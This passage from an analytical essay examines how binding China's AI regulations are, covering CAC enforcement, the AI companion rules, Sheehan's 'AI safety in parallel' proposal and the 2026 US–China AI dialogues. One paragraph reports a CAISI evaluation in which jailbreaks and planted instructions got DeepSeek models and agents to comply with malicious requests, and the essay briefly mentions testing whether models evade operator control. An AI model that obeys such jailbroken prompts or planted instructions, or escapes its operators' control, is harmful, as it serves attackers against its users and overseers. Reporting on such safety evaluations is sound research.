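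These numbers show that the regulator is busy, but not how hard it presses the big developers. Xinhua describes ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's chatbot as platforms helping with the campaign. The penalties on smaller companies are light. In September 2026 the CAC published ten anonymised enforcement cases, two of them about AI. A company in Sichuan had run a chatbot and image generator without labels or a security assessment, and officials ordered the service offline. A company in Jiangsu had resold access to several models through two websites, also without an assessment, and got a warning. Six of the eight other cases, which were about cybersecurity and personal data, ended in fines. Neither AI case did, which may reflect the CAC's decision to drop the fine from the generative AI measures in 2023. Being taken offline can still cost a company more than a small fine.

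The rules on delivery workers' algorithms seem to have bound the companies, at least for a time, without clearly helping the workers they were meant to protect. After the rules came out, an engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan claimed in its registry filing that its software calculates four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Both accounts count against the prediction that companies neglect the protective articles. But Sheehan did not try to measure whether the workers' lives improved, and he says anecdotal evidence suggests the work is still gruelling and precarious.

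### Labels and AI companions

The CAC made its labelling rules much less vague than the earlier duty to spread "positive energy". It had a national standard with the technical details ready in advance, which took effect with the labelling regulation on 1 September 2025. An inspector can check whether a label is there far more easily than whether a news feed is positive enough. Enforcement followed quickly, and *China TMT*, an update on late 2025 from the law firm Bird & Bird, lists missing visible and hidden labels among the problems the CAC was pursuing.

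Labelling is less clear evidence that the aims of Chinese regulation are widening. Labels protect people from fraud and fakes, but the hidden label in a file also records which service produced the file and gives it a number, which could help officials trace a post they dislike.

The rules on AI companions are a better test, because emotional dependence on a chatbot has little to do with the party's control of news. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, call the draft rules "a significant expansion" beyond the early focus on content. They note that Chinese discussions often cite the case of an American teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on Character.ai. They also trace the approach to China's restrictions on children's video gaming. The 2023 generative AI measures had mentioned addiction, but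 gave no details and led to no follow-up.

The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* sets out the main requirements. Providers may not cater to users so much that they become dependent. They must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, get a parent's consent for users under 14, and step in when a user seems suicidal. A service needs a safety assessment at launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. App stores must check that the provider has filed the assessment.

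Large companies reacted before the deadline. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported on 5 July that ByteDance and Alibaba were about to disable the custom characters that users had built in Doubao and Qwen. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users that spring, and Qwen had about 166 million. Tencent had removed the equivalent feature from its chatbot in June. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives.

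This is the best evidence so far that a written rule can change what Chinese AI companies do. They gave up a popular feature shortly before a known date, and nobody has reported officials ordering individual companies to do so. Officials may have applied pressure in private, but the timing suggests that the regulation itself was part of the reason. The episode also counts against sceptics who think only the political articles bind companies.

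The effect was uneven, though. Smaller companion apps kept running, and ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which is built around such characters. Maoxiang has a restricted mode for minors, but Just Security found that the app's privacy policy makes age checks optional: the company "may" require them. Minors can also register with an adult's phone number or identity details. The safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, although addressing that harm is what makes these rules new.

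Siskind and Ummettala (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, reject China's approach as a model for the United States. But they credit Beijing with being willing to assess the risks of emotionally persuasive AI, and want Washington to start doing the same. They worry that AI companions could shape people's beliefs on a large scale, and the party may well share that worry. But ideology alone would give the government little reason to have conversations interrupted after two hours.

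Companies also opposed the draft, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected to ignore the rules. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm, wrote that the draft imposed "very high compliance obligations" and predicted that AI companies would collectively object. Ding, who translated the article, argues that pushing back against the government is part of such people's job, and that foreign observers overlook this because they can't imagine Chinese companies having interests of their own.

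### Did China regulate heavily and still catch up?

Sheehan's June 2026 article used this evidence in an American policy debate. President Trump had just signed an order inviting companies to submit powerful models for government testing thirty days before release. He had cancelled an earlier version, which asked for ninety days, because he feared losing America's lead over China. Sheehan replied that China had largely caught up with the United States over the previous four years while under "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations".

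Sheehan does not claim that regulation caused China's gains on America in AI. He credits China's researchers and the engineering resources of companies like Alibaba, and adds that America's advantages in capital and computing power have since helped it regain some ground. But he thinks the style of regulation helped. China issued narrow rules quickly and revised them often. Officials who knew little about algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with companies, which made enforcement more reasonable.

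One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that any regulation means losing the AI race, but Chinese companies' catch-up is a counterexample only if the rules burdened them. Zhang disputes that they did. She predicted in 2024 that leniency might give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, so the catch-up supports her account at least as well as Sheehan's. It would also fit a third possibility, that the rules held Chinese companies back and they would otherwise have done even better.

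The generative AI measures exempt models that a company has not offered to the public, so researchers can train and improve a model without asking the CAC. Most of the burden comes at release. China's experience therefore suggests that a country can put heavy checks on public launches without crippling its research, but it offers much less evidence about rules that would restrict the research itself.

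Application dates, refusals and compliance costs for individual companies would be the most useful evidence for judging whether the rules bind at little cost or barely bind at all. If large developers spend little and never have to change or delay a product, Zhang is closer to the truth. Researchers could also compare the service a company offers in mainland China with a version of the same model it offers abroad, where the rules don't apply. If the two versions differ only in their political answers, that would support the view that the rules are mainly censorship. Differences in how they handle discrimination or respond to suicidal users would suggest that the other requirements bind as well.

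For now, the long waits of 2023 and the loss of the custom characters in 2026 support Sheehan's view that the rules bind large companies, but the light penalties and the four-click setting support Zhang's doubts about how much the rules protect the public. The cost of complying has probably fallen since 2023, as standards replaced informal bargaining and officials learned the technology, but only the companies and the CAC have the figures to confirm this.

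## What the argument implies for US–China talks on AI safety

If China's AI rules bind large companies, they are evidence that Beijing could force its developers to take precautions against catastrophic risks, but not that its leaders want to or would make good partners in talks on AI safety. A regulator can test every chatbot on Tiananmen without checking whether the chatbot could help someone make a pathogen.

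The double meaning of *anquan* makes this gap easy to miss, because a translated "safety evaluation" sounds like a test for dangerous abilities. In August 2024, Sheehan explained that the evaluations in the first two regulations were instead meant to stop politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights. The term "human control" is also ambiguous. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Lee (2026) notes that Xi has called for human control over AI and asks whose control he means.

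### What Chinese experts and officials fear

In his 2024 article, Sheehan looked for separate evidence of concern about catastrophic risks and found it first among scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, who runs a large AI laboratory and has lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper about machines that improve themselves until they far surpass humans. The paper said that without enough countermeasures, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, began giving similar warnings more often in 2023. These scientists' views matter because Chinese officials consult senior academics when making policy, while company executives have less of a public voice than in America.

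In July 2024, the decision of the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese text uses *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", so Sheehan worked out the meaning from the surrounding passage. The clause appears in a section on disasters and public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity, and the decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. This is good evidence that the leaders were not thinking only about censorship, but it doesn't show which disasters they had in mind. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while a *People's Daily* article called for research into "frontier safety technology".

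In May 2024 the start-up Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges announced at a summit in Seoul. Other Chinese firms later joined a domestic pledge. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and America. The association is a network of existing bodies and has no power over companies.

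Sheehan's own surveys suggest that catastrophe is still not the main worry among people who influence Chinese rules. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, he had some of them rank a list of seven risks over the coming decade. He reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the effect on employment rose from sixth place to second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else. He doesn't give catastrophic risk's rank in either year, but it was on the list, so it must have finished well behind those two in 2026. Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific", and each covered only about a dozen people, but the results fit what officials publish. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described six categories of AI risk and began with political security, including fake videos of leaders that might set off unrest.

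The strongest evidence on the other side came in November 2026, when an article in *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). The article did not call for slowing down.

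Tests of Chinese models show how wide the gap can be in practice. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a prompt to get round safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. Yet CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as the American ones.

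A sceptic would expect roughly this from a company whose regulator checks political answers most carefully. But the tests are more than a year old and covered only one developer, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the controls on selling chips to China.

### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan set out his approach to the talks in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026). He calls it "AI safety in parallel" and assumes that binding agreements with real force are "probably not possible right now".

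Each government would instead make its own companies' models safer because that protects its own country, whatever the other government does. Sheehan's work on regulation matters here because Beijing's self-interest will produce safer models only if Beijing can make developers comply, and the chatbot filings and companion rules suggest that it can. Beijing must also see catastrophic risk as a threat to China, and the evidence for that from scientists, party documents and surveys is mixed.

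The two countries would also exchange methods of testing models, through the official dialogue or, on less sensitive subjects, through unofficial meetings of experts. Americans have more experience testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operators' control. A Chinese laboratory could use those tests even if companies ignored every CAC regulation. In return, Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from China's system of registration, testing and technical standards without copying its controls on speech. They would learn little from a system that companies ignore, so this half of the exchange depends on the rules being real.

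Sheehan argues that long technical conversations can be useful even if neither side trusts the other. Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but in his view such a conversation usually reveals whether the other side has thought hard about the danger and worked on safeguards. He calls the result confidence in the other side's understanding. Without it, leaders in each country will probably assume that the other is racing recklessly, and may decide to do the same. The value of these conversations depends partly on whether Chinese developers have to follow the rules, because only then can an American who learns how Chinese filing works predict something about how a new model will be tested.

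Finally, Sheehan rules out bargaining, especially any deal in which China does more on safety and America relaxes its controls on chips. Making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort, he argues, and a government that does it as a concession will do it half-heartedly. If chips are all that Chinese officials want to discuss, he would walk away. None of this depends on whether China's existing regulations are real. Someone who thinks those regulations are worthless could still support sharing tests with China and refusing to trade chips for safety, but would have less reason to expect much from Beijing.

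### Leaks, promises and modest aims

Talks about testing could leak capability because, as Sheehan accepts, there can be a fine line between working out how to test for a dangerous ability and working out how to build it. His rule of thumb is that if a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, America should probably want even its adversaries to have it. His 2024 article noted that the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War to prevent accidental nuclear detonations, but added that AI safety had no equivalent yet.

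The percentages are the weak point because nobody can measure them reliably before sharing the technique. Where direct technical exchange seems too risky, Sheehan would have officials discuss broader approaches to testing, which would reduce leaks but also limit what each side learns.

Sheehan's plan doesn't rely on promises, so it largely avoids the worry that nobody can verify what China promises. But a developer can understand a risk well and still do little about it. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, so its engineers may have known about the weaknesses that CAISI found. A Chinese official could give a well-informed account of jailbreaks while companies kept releasing models that are vulnerable to them.

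CAISI's work suggests a partial remedy. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and American testers can check their safeguards without Beijing's permission. But testers can do this only after a model is released, so they would miss a dangerous model that a company kept private. China's generative AI measures don't cover that case either.

Others will find the plan too modest. Sheehan mentions proposals for a non-proliferation treaty for AI and concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient". He treats binding agreements as a bonus, to pursue if the technology makes them necessary. Some Chinese experts have already endorsed more ambitious limits. In March 2024 Yao and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, joined Western scientists in Beijing in signing a statement on red lines that AI developers should not cross. Their signatures are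 evidence that such ideas have some support in China, though they did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round under President Biden, but in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

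After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. China counts a meeting in New York on 20 September as the first session. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying the session was part of the regular trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led those consultations. The official Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the AI discussion one sentence.

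Xi visited Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which match closely. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither government agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said this was China's position too.

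Bessent's plans for the dialogue resembled Sheehan's. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had yet explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

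Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but the Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little. Neither government seems to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

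The firmest results are therefore the dialogue and the incident channel, which both governments announced in nearly the same words. The arrangement also carries the risk Sheehan warned about, since the officials who discuss AI safety also negotiate tariffs. So far there is no sign that they have traded safety for access to chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

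### Chinese reactions to a slowdown

American debates about slowing AI down often come back to China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes the argument he keeps hearing, that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on Chinese "distillation" of American models (training a model on another model's answers). Beijing's response to Amodei seemed to confirm the argument Thompson describes.

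China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Later editorials in state media argued that Amodei wanted to hold Chinese companies back and then use America's lead to write global safety rules without China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), also in Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought the American supporters and opponents of a slowdown shared the goal of containing China.

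In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) say they think many observers misread these replies. They think that when someone combines a technology proposal with an attack on the Chinese Communist Party, the party will always answer the attack. They point out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said over the summer that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media covered those statements, but the government made no official response. The lack of response supports their reading a little, although officials may have thought the earlier statements unimportant.

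Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection outside the government. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. In conversation, some influential policy experts expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down as one possible response. Since Sheehan and Zhuang don't name these experts, we can't tell how much influence they have or whether they would say the same in public.

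Gao Wen's public position is less encouraging. He told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao argued that regulation should make AI systems trustworthy instead of holding the technology back. He had warned of catastrophe five years earlier, so even Chinese experts who take the danger seriously may oppose a slowdown.

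Sheehan and Zhuang argue that China's scepticism about the idea leaves more room for policy than outright rejection would, though they do not claim that China is embracing it. A slowdown proposal without new chip controls would be a fairer test of Chinese opinion, but Amodei could not easily make one, because he thinks the size of America's lead limits how much it can slow down.
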